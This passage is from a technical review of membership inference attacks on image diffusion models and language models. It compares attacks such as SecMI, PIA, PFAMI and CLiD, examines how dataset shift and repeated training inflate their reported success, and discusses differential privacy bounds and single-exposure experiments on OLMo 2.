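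Guo, Han and Wu (2026) tested a different form of distillation in *Adaptive Diffusion Freezing*. They had a teacher model generate images, discarded those too close to real training images, and trained a student model only on the rest. Attacks on the student were much less successful, but its images were substantially worse.

Their own method reduces how much the model trains on each image. It divides the training set into ten groups and trains normally for five epochs, recording how fast the loss falls for each group at each timestep. After that, it excludes three of the ten groups from training at each timestep, and is most likely to exclude those whose loss fell fastest. Repeated runs had an average FID of 17.2, compared with 18.2 for the undefended model, and all the attacks became less accurate.

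Leaving out timesteps at random, with the same total reduction in training, protected members less well, so the benefit did not come only from training less on each image. The benefit was modest in some settings, such as on a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3, where the AUC of GSA fell only from 0.682 to 0.653.

Augmentation, which alters the training images at random, makes it harder for a model to memorise any exact image. In tests by Pang and colleagues, randomly mirroring the training images lowered the AUC of the loss-based attack from 0.909 to 0.536, but GSA still reached 0.874. RandAugment, which alters images in more ways, lowered the AUC of both attacks to about 0.5. Guo and colleagues found only a small benefit from masking out a random square of each image.

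### Differential privacy

None of these defences comes with a guarantee against attacks that nobody has tried yet. Differential privacy does, by limiting how much any single example can affect the trained model. A training method satisfies it with parameter ε if replacing one training example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. One such outcome is that the attacker answers "member", so

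TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR

Subtracting the FPR from both sides, and using the fact that it is at most 1, gives a bound that Yeom and colleagues proved:

**membership advantage ≤ e^ε − 1**

For ε = 0.1, the advantage is at most about 0.105. Once ε exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69), the bound is greater than 1 and no longer limits the advantage.

The definition also applies to the answer "non-member", which gives a tighter limit of (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), and this is below 1 for every ε.

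| ε | Bound e^ε − 1 | Tighter bound on advantage | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.05 | 1.1% |
| 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 2.0% |
| 1 | no limit | 0.46 | 2.7% |
| 4 | no limit | 0.96 | 55% |
| 10 | no limit | 0.9999 | over 99.9% |

The guarantee is still useful at ε = 1 against an attacker who needs few false alarms, but at ε = 10 it allows an almost perfect attack. In practice, developers use DP-SGD, which caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise before each update. Its guarantee includes a small extra probability of failure, δ, which slightly loosens the limits on the attacker.

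Actual attacks do far worse than the differential privacy guarantee allows. *DIME* (2026) tested five attacks on models trained for 500 epochs on 1,000 images. Without protection, the attacks' AUCs ranged from 0.777 to 0.869. With DP-SGD, no attack found a reliable signal, and success was no lower at ε = 1 than at ε = 10. With only 1,000 members, the experiment could have missed a small leak, and a future attack might get closer to the theoretical limit.

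Exposure depends on the type of model as well as on ε. *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* (2025) found that diffusion models were more vulnerable than GANs with the same privacy guarantee, and attributed the difference to how the two are trained.

The main obstacle to differentially private training is image quality. When Hu and Pang trained a model on 1,000 faces with DP-SGD at ε = 19.62, their attack's TPR at 10% FPR fell to 15% or less at every timestep, but the FID rose from 57.9 to 393.9, so the model was practically useless. In a more recent comparison by Guo and colleagues, adding more noise again reduced leakage but worsened image quality, and their own method gave better images for the same resistance to the attacks they tested. A model that has learned almost nothing has little to leak, so a failed attack on a differentially private model is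 reassuring only if the model still generates usable images.

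## Which attack papers on image generators ignored overfitting, and does their success survive without it?

SecMI, PIA and PFAMI are three widely used attacks on diffusion models, all published in 2023. All three papers discuss overfitting, but they test the attacks mostly on models that had trained on each image many times, often hundreds or thousands. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, which trained for about one epoch, the attacks do little better than guessing when members and non-members come from similar data. They can work very well on fine-tuned models, but much of that success disappears when the fine-tuning is more moderate.

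### How the attacks turn the loss gap into a score

All three attacks rely on members having a lower loss than non-members. They are designed to measure this difference more reliably than a single draw of random noise allows, without the many reference models that LiRA needs. Like the loss threshold attack, they require the model's intermediate outputs.

*Are Diffusion Models Vulnerable to Membership Inference Attacks?* (Duan, Kong and colleagues, 2023) introduced SecMI, an attack that uses no random noise. A diffusion model can remove noise from an image by a fixed rule, and the same rule run in reverse adds noise. The attacker uses the reversed rule to bring the image to timestep 100, goes one step further, takes one step back, and measures the squared distance between the two images at timestep 100. A small distance suggests that the original image is a member of the training set. This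 takes 12 queries to the model. A second version of the attack passes the error at each pixel to a neural network trained on known members and non-members.

PIA, from Kong, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient Membership Inference Attack for the Diffusion Model by Proximal Initialization*, needs only two queries. The attacker first gives the model the clean image x at timestep 0 and records the noise it predicts, f(x, 0). The attacker then mixes that prediction into the image as if it were the random noise, and asks the model to predict it again at a later timestep:

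score = ‖f(x, 0) − f(√aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · f(x, 0), t)‖

This score is almost the training loss, with the model's own prediction in place of the random noise. A low score again suggests that the image is a member. A variant called PIAN first rescales the predicted noise so that it looks more like the noise used in training.

PFAMI compares an image with altered copies. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Probabilistic Fluctuation based Membership Inference Attack for Diffusion Models*, argue that a memorised image sits at a local peak of the model's probability distribution, so a small change to it should raise the loss noticeably. In the simpler version, the attacker averages the loss on the image over ten timesteps, does the same for a slightly cropped copy, and compares the two averages. This partly corrects for how hard the image is to denoise, since an easy image usually stays easy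 after cropping. Fu and colleagues also use one reference model to improve this correction.

### The models in the original tests

The three papers tested small models trained from scratch, fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion, and Stable Diffusion as released.

| Attack | Small models | Fine-tuned Stable Diffusion | Stable Diffusion as released |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecMI | 25,000 or 50,000 training images | 15,000 updates on 416 images; 150,000 updates on 2,500 | Versions 1.4 and 1.5 |
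| PIA | Same settings as SecMI | – | Version 1.5 |
| PFAMI | 30,000 or 50,000 training images, at most 500 epochs | Same setup as SecMI, on the 416 images | – |

Duan and colleagues do not report the number of epochs for their small models, but they used the default settings, and their sample images come from the 800,000th update. With the standard 128 images per update, a model trained on half of CIFAR-10 would have processed each image 4,096 times by then. *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models* (Liang and You, 2024) lists the same figure in its audit of these papers. Carlini et al. identified 99% of members at almost exactly this number of exposures.

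Even with that much training, the newer attacks caught far fewer members than LiRA did. Kong and colleagues compared them on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Queries per image | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 1 | 0.847 | 6.9% |
| SecMI | 12 | 0.881 | 9.1% |
| PIA | 2 | 0.885 | 13.7% |
| PIAN | 2 | 0.878 | 31.2% |

Replacing the plain loss with a more elaborate score raised the AUC by less than 0.04. The improvement at a low false positive rate was larger, especially for PIAN.

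Duan and colleagues named overfitting as the reason their attack works, and criticised earlier papers for training on a tenth of a dataset or less, which makes overfitting worse. They also tried to reduce it. Randomly mirroring the training images lowered the accuracy of the simpler SecMI attack from over 90% to 81%. Stronger augmentation and a penalty on large parameters produced models that generated only distorted or meaningless images, so they could not test the attack properly. They did not report results for earlier checkpoints, which would have been less overfitted without any change to the training method.

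They also took the FID of their generated images, 9.66 against members and 9.85 against non-members, as a sign that diffusion models generalise well. But SecMI had an AUC of 0.881 on CIFAR-10, so the nearly equal FIDs did not mean that the model treated the two groups alike.

Fu and colleagues made overfitting central to their argument. They describe earlier attacks as dependent on it and their own models as free of it, because they penalised large parameters and stopped training before the validation loss rose. But as explained above, stopping at that point does not guarantee a small generalisation gap. Their results suggest that the gap wasn't small, because the simpler version of SecMI, which looks only for lower errors on members, reached an AUC of 0.741 on their model of celebrity faces. PFAMI reached 0.965, so it distinguishes members from non-members better on the same model, but this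 doesn't show that it works without overfitting.

### Tests on Stable Diffusion with mismatched images

The tests on Stable Diffusion as released avoid the problem of repeated training, because version 1.5 trained for about one epoch on some 600 million captioned web images from the LAION collection. SecMI still reached an AUC of 0.701 and identified 18.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate. Duan and colleagues concluded that the attack remains effective on large pre-trained models.

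However, their non-members came from a different collection, MS-COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs with written descriptions. Kong and colleagues made the same choice. An attacker could therefore succeed by recognising which collection a picture came from. The scores could also differ because COCO photographs are harder for the model to denoise than typical LAION pictures.

Liang and You tested this by attacking the same model twice, changing only where the non-members came from. The second time, they used pictures from another part of LAION that the model had not trained on. They call their set of tests CopyMark.

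| Attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5 | AUC, COCO non-members | AUC, LAION non-members | TPR at 1% FPR, COCO | TPR at 1% FPR, LAION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecMI | 0.699 | 0.523 | 28.9% | 1.3% |
| PIA | 0.762 | 0.535 | 31.2% | 1.3% |
| PFAMI | 0.587 | 0.510 | 21.2% | 1.6% |

Both tests use the same model, so a difference in training cannot explain the drop. Nearly all the earlier success on Stable Diffusion must have come from dataset shift.

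The remaining signal is very weak but may not be zero. With 2,500 members and 2,500 non-members, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.008, so PIA's AUC of 0.535 is more than four standard errors above guessing. Either membership is slightly detectable after one epoch, or the two groups of LAION pictures still differ slightly in some other way.

### The blind classifier

Liang and You tested how well an attacker could separate members from non-members without querying the diffusion model, by training an ordinary image classifier on the two groups. Any success the classifier has on new images must come from differences between the groups. If this "blind" classifier does as well as an attack, the attack's success is not evidence of a leak.

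The table gives the classifier's results on images it was not trained on, alongside the best AUC among SecMI, PIA and PFAMI. CommonCanvas is a text-to-image model trained for one epoch on about 2.5 million openly licensed pictures, and Kohaku was fine-tuned for one epoch on 5.2 million comic images.

| Model | Members | Non-members | Blind TPR | Blind FPR | Best AUC of the three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
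| Face generator, 500 epochs | CelebA-HQ | FFHQ | 99.3% | 0.9% | 0.917 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | LAION | COCO | 90.0% | 11.6% | 0.762 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | LAION | LAION | 45.9% | 39.4% | 0.535 |
| CommonCanvas | CommonCatalog | COCO | 88.0% | 15.6% | 0.518 |
| Kohaku | HakuBooru | HakuBooru | 42.0% | 30.6% | 0.505 |

The classifier easily separates the groups in the two older setups, the face generator and Stable Diffusion with COCO. On the matched LAION images, it does only slightly better than guessing, but even that suggests some dataset shift remains. That shift could explain PIA's faint signal.

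Liang and You call the dataset shift in CommonCanvas minor, but the blind classifier is almost as good there as on the older Stable Diffusion test. SecMI, PIA and PFAMI nevertheless do little better than guessing. A shift that is obvious from the pictures therefore helps a loss-based attack only if it also makes the model's loss lower on members than on non-members.

Liang and You attribute the face-generator setup to Fu and colleagues, but Fu and colleagues say they drew both members and non-members from the same collection of celebrity faces. Dataset shift is therefore a much weaker objection to their experiments on small models than repeated training, which is a fair one.

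The benchmark also tested GSA, a gradient-based attack. It did better than the loss-based attacks on the matched LAION pictures, with a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 27% in its best result. But the published table also lists 56% and 42% for the same version of GSA, and the two results should agree because the attack's threshold was fixed. Either false positive rate is too high for the attack to be useful as evidence about a single picture. The better result, if correct, would still imply a clear difference between members and non-members, so the failure of SecMI, PIA and PFAMI does not show that every membership attack on Stable Diffusion would fail. LiRA would be the natural next test, but it would require training many models of this size.

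### Fewer updates and more augmentation

CopyMark isolates the effect of dataset shift but provides much less evidence about the effect of repeated training, because Stable Diffusion and a small CIFAR-10 model differ in size, design and data as well as in the number of epochs. Measuring the effect of repeated training requires training the same model on the same images for different lengths of time.

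*Membership Inference on Text-to-image Diffusion Models via Conditional Likelihood Discrepancy* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares longer and shorter fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Both runs used 2,500 MS-COCO images for training and another 2,500 as non-members. One model trained for 150,000 updates, as in the SecMI paper. The other trained for 50,000, or 20 updates per training image, which is roughly the ratio in the official fine-tuning examples from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The shorter run also used those examples' default augmentation, random cropping and mirroring.

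This comparison changes both training length and augmentation. Zhai and colleagues mention augmentation only for the shorter run and partly attribute PFAMI's drop between the two settings to it, so the longer run evidently had none. A third model, trained for 50,000 updates without augmentation, helps separate the two effects. Each cell below gives the AUC, then the TPR at 1% FPR. CLiD is Zhai and colleagues' own attack.

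| Attack | 150,000 updates, no augmentation | 50,000 updates, no augmentation | 50,000 updates, augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 0.900; 32.3% | 0.727; 7.7% | 0.619; 1.9% |
| PIA | 0.751; 5.1% | 0.593; 2.0% | 0.555; 1.8% |
| SecMI | 0.908; 50.6% | 0.811; 13.7% | 0.654; 3.9% |
| PFAMI | 0.986; 78.0% | 0.871; 18.4% | 0.604; 2.7% |
| CLiD | 0.999; 99.1% | 0.995; 91.7% | 0.961; 67.5% |

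For the loss threshold attack, cutting the number of updates by two thirds lowered the AUC by 0.17, and augmentation lowered it by a further 0.11. Training length therefore had a larger effect than augmentation, and a far larger one than the choice between the plain loss and SecMI, whose AUCs were almost the same after 150,000 updates.

Augmentation lowered PFAMI's AUC by 0.27, more than the 0.12 lost to shorter training. The attack measures how much the loss rises when the attacker crops the image. That rise is smaller if the model also trained on cropped versions, because it has learned those too. At a low false positive rate, however, shorter training alone had already cut PFAMI's TPR from 78.0% to 18.4% before augmentation was added.

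PIA's published results after long training are identical to the last digit on MS-COCO and a second dataset, Flickr, for all three measures, so one set is probably a copying error.

Zhai and colleagues also attacked models at various points in training, this time with augmentation throughout. CLiD was effective after 25,000 updates, while the other attacks reached a similar level only at around 150,000. Augmentation therefore delays membership leakage but does not prevent it.

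Results on the other datasets are similar overall. On 416 Pokémon pictures, cutting training from 15,000 to 7,500 updates and adding augmentation lowered the loss threshold attack's AUC from 0.918 to 0.660. On Flickr, its AUC fell from 0.903 to 0.566, although the training set also grew from 2,500 to 10,000 images.

### Conditional overfitting

CLiD kept most of its success because it measures a different kind of overfitting, in the link a text-to-image model learns between images and their captions. Zhai and colleagues found that these models overfit this link more than they overfit the images themselves, and they call this conditional overfitting.

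They first checked for overfitting with FID. Using a fine-tuned model, they generated images from the captions of members and of non-members, and compared each set with the real images. The generated images matched the real ones more closely for members. The difference was largest with full captions and shrank when they cut the captions to two thirds or one third, or left them out.

The attack applies the same idea to one image at a time. The attacker computes the loss once with the caption c and once without it, using the same timestep and noise:

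score = average of [loss on x without a caption − loss on x with caption c]

A caption helps the model predict the noise in any image it describes, but it should help more if the model trained on that exact pair. Suppose adding the caption lowers the loss on a member from 0.10 to 0.07, and the loss on an easier non-member from 0.06 to 0.05. The loss threshold attack would pick the non-member because its loss is lower, while CLiD would pick the member because its caption lowered the loss by 0.03 instead of 0.01. Subtracting the loss with the caption from the loss without it removes part of the effect of an image's difficulty, much as a reference model does in LiRA.

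The full attack compares the complete caption with four reduced versions, one of them empty, and combines the result with the ordinary loss. It takes 15 queries. Zhai and colleagues used a reference model to set the weight of each part.

After the moderate training, CLiD had an AUC of 0.961 on MS-COCO, 0.947 on Flickr and 0.933 on the Pokémon pictures. It caught between 54% and 68% of members at a 1% false positive rate. None of the earlier attacks caught 6% or more on any of these datasets.

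The developer can do little about this by editing captions. Rephrasing every caption before training lowered the AUC on MS-COCO only from 0.961 to 0.938, and deleting 30% of the words lowered it to 0.915. Giving half of the images the wrong captions lowered it to 0.674, but made the generated images much worse, raising FID from 13.2 to 18.3.

An attacker who has the image but not its caption does less well. When Zhai and colleagues replaced the real captions with ones written by an image-captioning model, CLiD's AUC fell to 0.833 and its TPR at 1% FPR fell to 19.8%. This is often the more realistic test, because a photographer who finds a picture in a suspected training set may not know which caption the developer used.

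CLiD's success does not carry over to pre-training. On the released Stable Diffusion 1.5, with members and non-members both from LAION, its AUC was 0.678 and it identified 5.0% of members at 1% FPR. Zhai and colleagues got better results with CLiD than with any other attack they tried, but they acknowledge that its advantage is less clear here than on fine-tuned models.

Even this result may overstate the leak. The non-members came from a part of LAION with machine-translated captions, and CLiD depends heavily on captions. Zhai and colleagues removed examples with non-English characters, which an attacker could have used to tell the groups apart, but other traces of translation, such as unusual phrasing, could remain. The blind classifier in CopyMark would not detect these traces because it used only the images. A blind classifier for the captions would test whether the score of 0.678 reflects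 membership.

### Is long training unrealistic?

Liang and You call tests on over-trained models unrealistic. That is fair if the aim is to predict what happens with Stable Diffusion, but too strong as a general criticism. They acknowledge that long training is the default for small diffusion models because it improves the images. Anyone who trains a model on 25,000 pictures with the standard settings will process each one thousands of times. The SecMI and PIA results are valid evidence about such models, and both attacks were tested on members and non-members from the same datasets.

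Fine-tuned models are also realistic targets. The weights of large models are freely available, and many people adapt them to small collections, such as one artist's pictures. Zhai and colleagues focus on fine-tuning because they consider it more prone to copyright violations. They took their moderate setting from one company's examples, so it is an assumption about how people fine-tune. Someone who trained for longer to reproduce a style more closely would get a model much more like the one trained for 150,000 updates.

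Long training does not guarantee that these attacks succeed, either. On the face generator in CopyMark, which trained for 500 epochs, SecMI and PIA had AUCs of only 0.613 and 0.625, even with dataset shift. Kong and colleagues trained three speech generators for a million updates each. PIA reached an AUC of 0.996 on one that produces spectrograms, which are image-like representations of sound, but no more than 0.544 on two that produce audio directly. Kong and colleagues could not explain the difference. The number of updates is therefore informative only when comparing models of the same kind.

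### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Later work still builds on the same scores. *Enhancing Membership Inference Attacks on Diffusion Models from a Frequency-Domain Perspective* (2025) treats the loss threshold attack, SecMI and PIA as one family. In each, the membership score is the distance between what the model predicts at some timestep and what it should have predicted. *MGE* (2026) uses PIA to guide an attack that extracts training images, citing PIA's good balance between speed and accuracy.

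Methods that build on PIA are likely to inherit its dependence on overfitting. If PIA cannot separate members from non-members after one epoch, its score does very little to guide an extraction attack towards the training images. A new method therefore needs testing at several levels of training, even if it improves on PIA at one of them.

Some recent experiments still use heavily trained models. *DIME*, the test of differentially private training described above, trains its models for 500 epochs. That is reasonable for checking whether a defence stops a strong leak, but the results on its unprotected models are weak evidence about the risk after one epoch.

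### What an evaluation should report

Five pieces of information would let a reader judge whether an attack's success depends on overfitting or on a flaw in the test.

- **Exposures per example.** The number of updates is not enough to work this out. Zhai and colleagues give 150,000 updates on 2,500 images but no batch size, which could mean 60 exposures with one image per update or 960 with sixteen.
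- **Training and held-out loss at the attacked checkpoint.** These figures, measured at the timesteps that the attack uses, would have tested Fu and colleagues' claim that their models were free of overfitting.
- **Attack success at several checkpoints.** After 150,000 updates, PFAMI and CLiD both had AUCs above 0.98. After 50,000 updates with augmentation, they were 0.604 and 0.961. A single heavily trained model would have hidden the most important difference between them.
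- **Matched non-members.** The safest method is to divide one collection at random before training. If the model already exists, the evaluator should run a blind classifier on everything the attack uses, including captions, and report its results beside those of the attack.
- **Thresholds set on separate data.** An attacker does not know who the members are, so cannot tune a threshold on them. In one of Zhai and colleagues' tests on Flickr, SecMI had an AUC of 0.893 but an accuracy of only 63%, because a threshold chosen on a reference model did not suit the target. PIA passed a similar test on CIFAR-10: a threshold set for 1% FPR on one model gave an average of 1.1% on three others, and still caught 16.8% of members.

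## Does longer training expose language models in the same way?

Longer training also exposes language models when it repeats the same text, sometimes after only two or three passes. But developers train large language models on most of their text only once or a few times, and a text becomes harder to detect as training continues without it.

Language models are a good test of whether repetition causes the leak. The diffusion models of Carlini et al. trained repeatedly on the same 25,000 images, so image quality rose together with the number of times the model saw each image. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) note in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* that training on a very large dataset often takes only a few epochs or even one, so a language model can improve over billions of tokens of mostly new text. A large language model should be badly exposed after one pass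 if better quality alone causes more leakage, but if repetition matters more, a text should be only slightly exposed until the model trains on it again.

Even in one pass over its training data, a language model may see a popular text many times, because the web contains many copies of it. In *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, Nik Khah (2026) counted exact copies of sentences in the published training data of two families of language models, OLMo 2 and Pythia. A sentence from the middle of *Moby Dick* appeared about a hundred times in OLMo 2's pretraining data and about ten times in Pythia's.

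### Repeated passes over the same text

LiRA needs many reference models, so running it on language models takes a lot of compute. A team of researchers did it by training thousands of models in the style of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. They took their texts from C4, a large collection of web pages, and for each experiment trained 128 reference models on random halves of a pool of texts.

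Most of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing. With that much data and a single epoch, LiRA's AUC stayed below 0.7, reaching 0.678 for a model with 140 million parameters. Removing about 4% of C4 as near-duplicates made almost no difference, so those duplicates do not explain the signal.

The team then varied the number of passes.

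| Parameters | Training texts | Passes completed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million | 2.2 million | 1 of 1 | 0.620 |
| 44 million | 1.1 million | 1 of 2 | 0.628 |
| 44 million | 1.1 million | 2 of 2 | 0.744 |
| 140 million | 7 million | 1 of 10 | 0.573 |
| 140 million | 7 million | 10 of 10 | 0.797 |
| 140 million | 524,000 | 1 of 20 | 0.604 |
| 140 million | 524,000 | 2 of 20 | 0.864 |
| 140 million | 524,000 | 3 of 20 | 0.944 |

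The cleanest comparison is between the two finished models with 44 million parameters. One was trained on 2.2 million texts once each, and the other on half as many texts twice each. The second was clearly more exposed to membership inference, although both had the same amount of training.

After its first epoch, the ten-epoch run had an AUC of 0.573, well below the 0.678 of the model trained for only one epoch. The team attributes the difference to the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The relevant comparison for choosing between one epoch and ten is therefore 0.678 with 0.797, a smaller rise than the one from 0.573 in the table.

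Two passes gave about the same AUC here as 200 exposures per image in Carlini et al.'s diffusion experiment (0.742). The models and data are too different for an exact comparison, but the language model may have needed fewer passes partly because it learns from every token each time it processes a text, whereas a diffusion model learns from only one timestep each time it processes an image.

The number of passes doesn't fully explain exposure either. The 140-million-parameter model was much more exposed after two passes over 524,000 texts than after ten passes over 7 million. The gradient calculation from earlier sections predicts the same increase in exposure per pass for both. But with 128 texts per update, a pass takes about 4,100 updates for the smaller set and about 55,000 for the larger one. The model may lose more of what it learned about a text when it goes longer before seeing that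 text again.

Fine-tuning gives the same result on a different kind of language model. *JUMP* (2026) fine-tuned LLaDA, which generates text by filling in masked words over several steps, and compared its own attack with a loss threshold. The results are averages over six kinds of text.

| Fine-tuning | Loss gap between members and non-members | Fall in non-member loss | AUC, loss threshold | AUC, JUMP | TPR at 1% FPR, JUMP |
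|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 epoch | 0.016 | 0.002 | 0.502 | 0.526 | 1.3% |
| 2 epochs | 0.030 | 0.027 | 0.506 | 0.732 | 9.4% |
| Best checkpoint within 4 epochs | 0.085 | 0.100 | 0.527 | 0.902 | 46.6% |

The gap and the success of the stronger attack grew together, while the model was still getting better on text it had not trained on (third column). Stopping training when the validation loss began to rise would therefore not have prevented this leak. An auditor who used only the loss threshold would have missed almost all of it, because texts differ in difficulty by much more than 0.085.

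### When a later epoch does worse

In the GPT-2 experiments, more passes over the training data raised AUC in every comparison, but did not always raise the true positive rate at very low false positive rates. For the model with 44 million parameters, the second pass did not significantly improve the true positive rate in that range, and at the lowest false positive rates the attack did worse after two passes than after one. The larger model showed a similar reversal over its ten epochs.

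An invented example shows how both can be true. Take 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members.

- After an early epoch, 20 members score above every non-member, and the attack cannot distinguish the other 980 from non-members. The AUC is 0.51. At an FPR of 0.1%, which allows one false alarm, the attack catches about 2% of members.
- After a later epoch, a member beats a typical non-member 80% of the time, but two non-members score above everyone else. The AUC is about 0.80. At an FPR of 0.1%, the attack catches nobody, because any threshold low enough to catch a member also lets in both of those non-members.

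Near-copies in the training data could explain why a few non-members have such extreme scores. If the model trained on a page almost identical to a non-member, more passes over that page would make the non-member look more like a member.

In these experiments, longer training increases exposure as measured by AUC, but it does not always increase exposure to an attacker who can tolerate almost no false positives. In the diffusion experiment of Carlini et al., AUC and the TPR at 1% FPR rose together, but the attack identified nearly all members, which left little room for the ROC curves to cross at that FPR.

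Many individual decisions are also close to arbitrary. The team tested about 16.8 million texts against models that were each trained on a different random half of them. On average, LiRA correctly flagged a given member in 54% of the models that had trained on it, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points across those models.

Even a confident membership decision was not evidence that the model would copy the text. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores after one epoch on the 140-million-parameter model, 713 were members. The team prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50. For the most exposed member, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of generating those tokens. In both language and diffusion models, membership can leak long before the model starts to reproduce the training example.

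### One exposure in an official training run

The GPT-2 models are small and were built for the experiment. Banaei and colleagues instead measured the effect of a single exposure in a training run that the Allen Institute for AI had used for a released model, OLMo 2 1B. That model first trains on 4 trillion tokens, then on 50 billion in a stage called mid-training. The team repeated mid-training with the official data in the official order, but replaced 0.135% of the tokens with its own documents.

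The institute's released run provided an almost ideal reference model. It had the same starting point and the same data everywhere else, so the inserted text was the main difference between the two models. The team also removed any candidate document that shared a passage of 40 words or more with the training data. This left 4,832 matched pairs for the main test, each with one document used once in mid-training and one never used in training.

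One exposure raised the log-probability of an inserted document by an average of 0.0221 per token relative to its partner, making each token about 2% more probable. In 85% of pairs, the inserted document gained more than its partner. But the standard deviation between pairs was 0.0309, larger than the average effect, so the result for one document is weak evidence.

The table shows how much the attacks depend on the reference model. Every attack except the loss threshold compares the document's average log-probability under the two models.

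| Reference model | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Same data and order, without the inserted documents | 0.767 | 3.8% |
| Same data in a different order | 0.745 | 3.7% |
| Published checkpoint from before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% |
| None (loss threshold) | 0.519 | 1.4% |

No real attacker would have the first reference. The second is more realistic but still assumes the attacker can obtain the official data. Without any reference, the loss barely distinguishes members from non-members when the two groups are equally difficult.

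Part of the problem is that training on some documents also helps with similar ones, which makes non-members look like members. About 90% of the inserted tokens came from arXiv. ArXiv papers that the model never saw gained 0.0421 per token over the reference model, nearly twice the 0.0232 that separated inserted arXiv papers from their partners.

Those arXiv papers set the threshold for every other kind of document in the table. When the team chose a separate threshold for each source, the overall TPR at 1% FPR rose from 3.8% to 16.5%. It was 52.0% for posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, but only 5.5% for arXiv papers. Short, formulaic posts were much easier to identify because their scores varied less, even though one exposure changed their log-probabilities by about the same amount.

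Weak evidence from individual documents also accumulates across a collection. With the ideal reference, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on one document from each pair, while the published checkpoint required 87. A publisher with many articles may therefore have a workable test when someone with one article does not, but only if the publisher can find comparable articles that the model never saw. When 13 unseen arXiv papers were compared with unseen Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as members more than 99.9% of the time.

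### From one exposure to eight

Banaei and colleagues also inserted some arXiv papers several times, usually spread across the stage. These results use the ideal reference and a threshold set on arXiv papers alone, so the figure for one exposure is higher than the 3.8% for all sources combined.

| Exposures | Average gain in log-probability per token | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 6% |
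| 2 | 0.040 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.080 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.159 | 79% |

The gain was almost exactly proportional to the number of exposures, up to 32. Detection improved more slowly than the gain, because papers with more exposures also differed more from one another. Still, most papers became detectable between four and eight exposures.

The true positive rates are rough because each level above one exposure had only about 100 pairs, so the threshold for a 1% FPR depended on one or two non-members. At eight exposures, it depended on a single paper. The trend is convincing because the average gain follows it closely, but another 100 pairs could easily have given a rate well above or below 79%.

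Packing the copies together made little difference to the final gain. When all four copies of a paper fell within 1% of the run, the gain was 0.076, compared with 0.080 when they were spread out. The figure for packed copies comes from only 60 pairs.

Nik Khah's results look much less alarming. Nik Khah ran the loss threshold attack on OLMo 2 1B with sentences from six novels, and grouped the members by their number of exact copies in the pretraining data. The AUC fell from 0.66 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies to 0.59 for 10 to 99 and 0.57 for 100 to 999, so more copies did not help the attack over this range.

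Even these modest scores probably overstate the leak. Most of the non-members were sentences from the same books with one word replaced by a near-synonym. The model assigned the original a higher probability by about the same margin whether it had appeared once or a hundred times, which suggests that the margin came from the author's better choice of word. The attack reached 0.83 on famous lines with a median of about 1,200 copies, but that test had only 12 members and 10 non-members, and famous lines are probably easy to predict for other reasons too.

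A more careful comparison used OLMo 2's and Pythia's losses on the same sentence. If OLMo 2's training data contained more copies of the sentence than Pythia's, OLMo 2's loss on it should be relatively lower. Among sentences from the same book, the rank correlation between the difference in copies and the difference in loss was −0.08 for models with about 7 billion parameters. The correlation had the expected sign, but the difference in copies explained less than 1% of the variation. For the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and its Pythia counterpart, the correlation was −0.07 and not statistically significant.

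These findings are consistent with the rapid rise between one and eight exposures. Banaei and colleagues tested whole papers shortly after the model had trained on them, using a nearly perfect reference model. Nik Khah tested sentences of 10 to 16 words whose copies were spread throughout pretraining, using either the loss alone or a comparison with a very different model. Repetition may have left a trace that Nik Khah's simpler tests could not detect.

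The kind of text matters as well. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2. Web pages in the training data had an average of nine copies, but the better attacks reached an AUC of only 0.62 on them. The same attacks reached 0.90 on a set of school maths problems used late in training, which had an average of 1.25 copies. Shi and colleagues conclude that repetition does not explain the pattern. This may be a little too strong for the maths problems, because OLMo 2 trained on problems from the same collection at two different stages, and a count for one stage may miss exposures in the other. But it is hard to explain that way why the web pages were difficult to detect despite their nine copies.

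### Benchmarks that split texts by date

Many earlier results on language models cannot settle the question because their tests separated members from non-members by date, which introduced dataset shift. In WikiMIA, for example, the members are Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and the non-members are articles from after 2023. Shi and colleagues list similar tests built from Stack Exchange posts and patents.

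With members and non-members matched by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality, the best attacks had an average AUC of 0.68. The loss threshold attack reached only 0.56 on pretraining text, close to the 0.519 that Banaei and colleagues found after matching for difficulty.

Removing the matching sometimes made an attack look worse. On web pages about mathematics, it raised the AUC of the loss threshold attack by 0.29 but lowered the AUC by 0.31 for a closely related attack that divides the loss by the compressed length of the text. A badly matched test can therefore miss a real leak or indicate one that doesn't exist, and there is no simple way to correct its score afterwards.

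### How a model forgets a text

An update on one text changes the model's parameters, and updates on other texts change them again. After enough later updates, the effect of the original one may be too small to detect. Jagielski and colleagues count an example as forgotten if, a given number of updates after the model last trained on it, a chosen membership or extraction attack does no better than a chosen success rate.

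The measurement compared pairs of models that differed only in whether they had been trained on a few extra examples, which were deliberately hard to learn without memorising them. Both models in each pair were then trained further on the same ordinary data.

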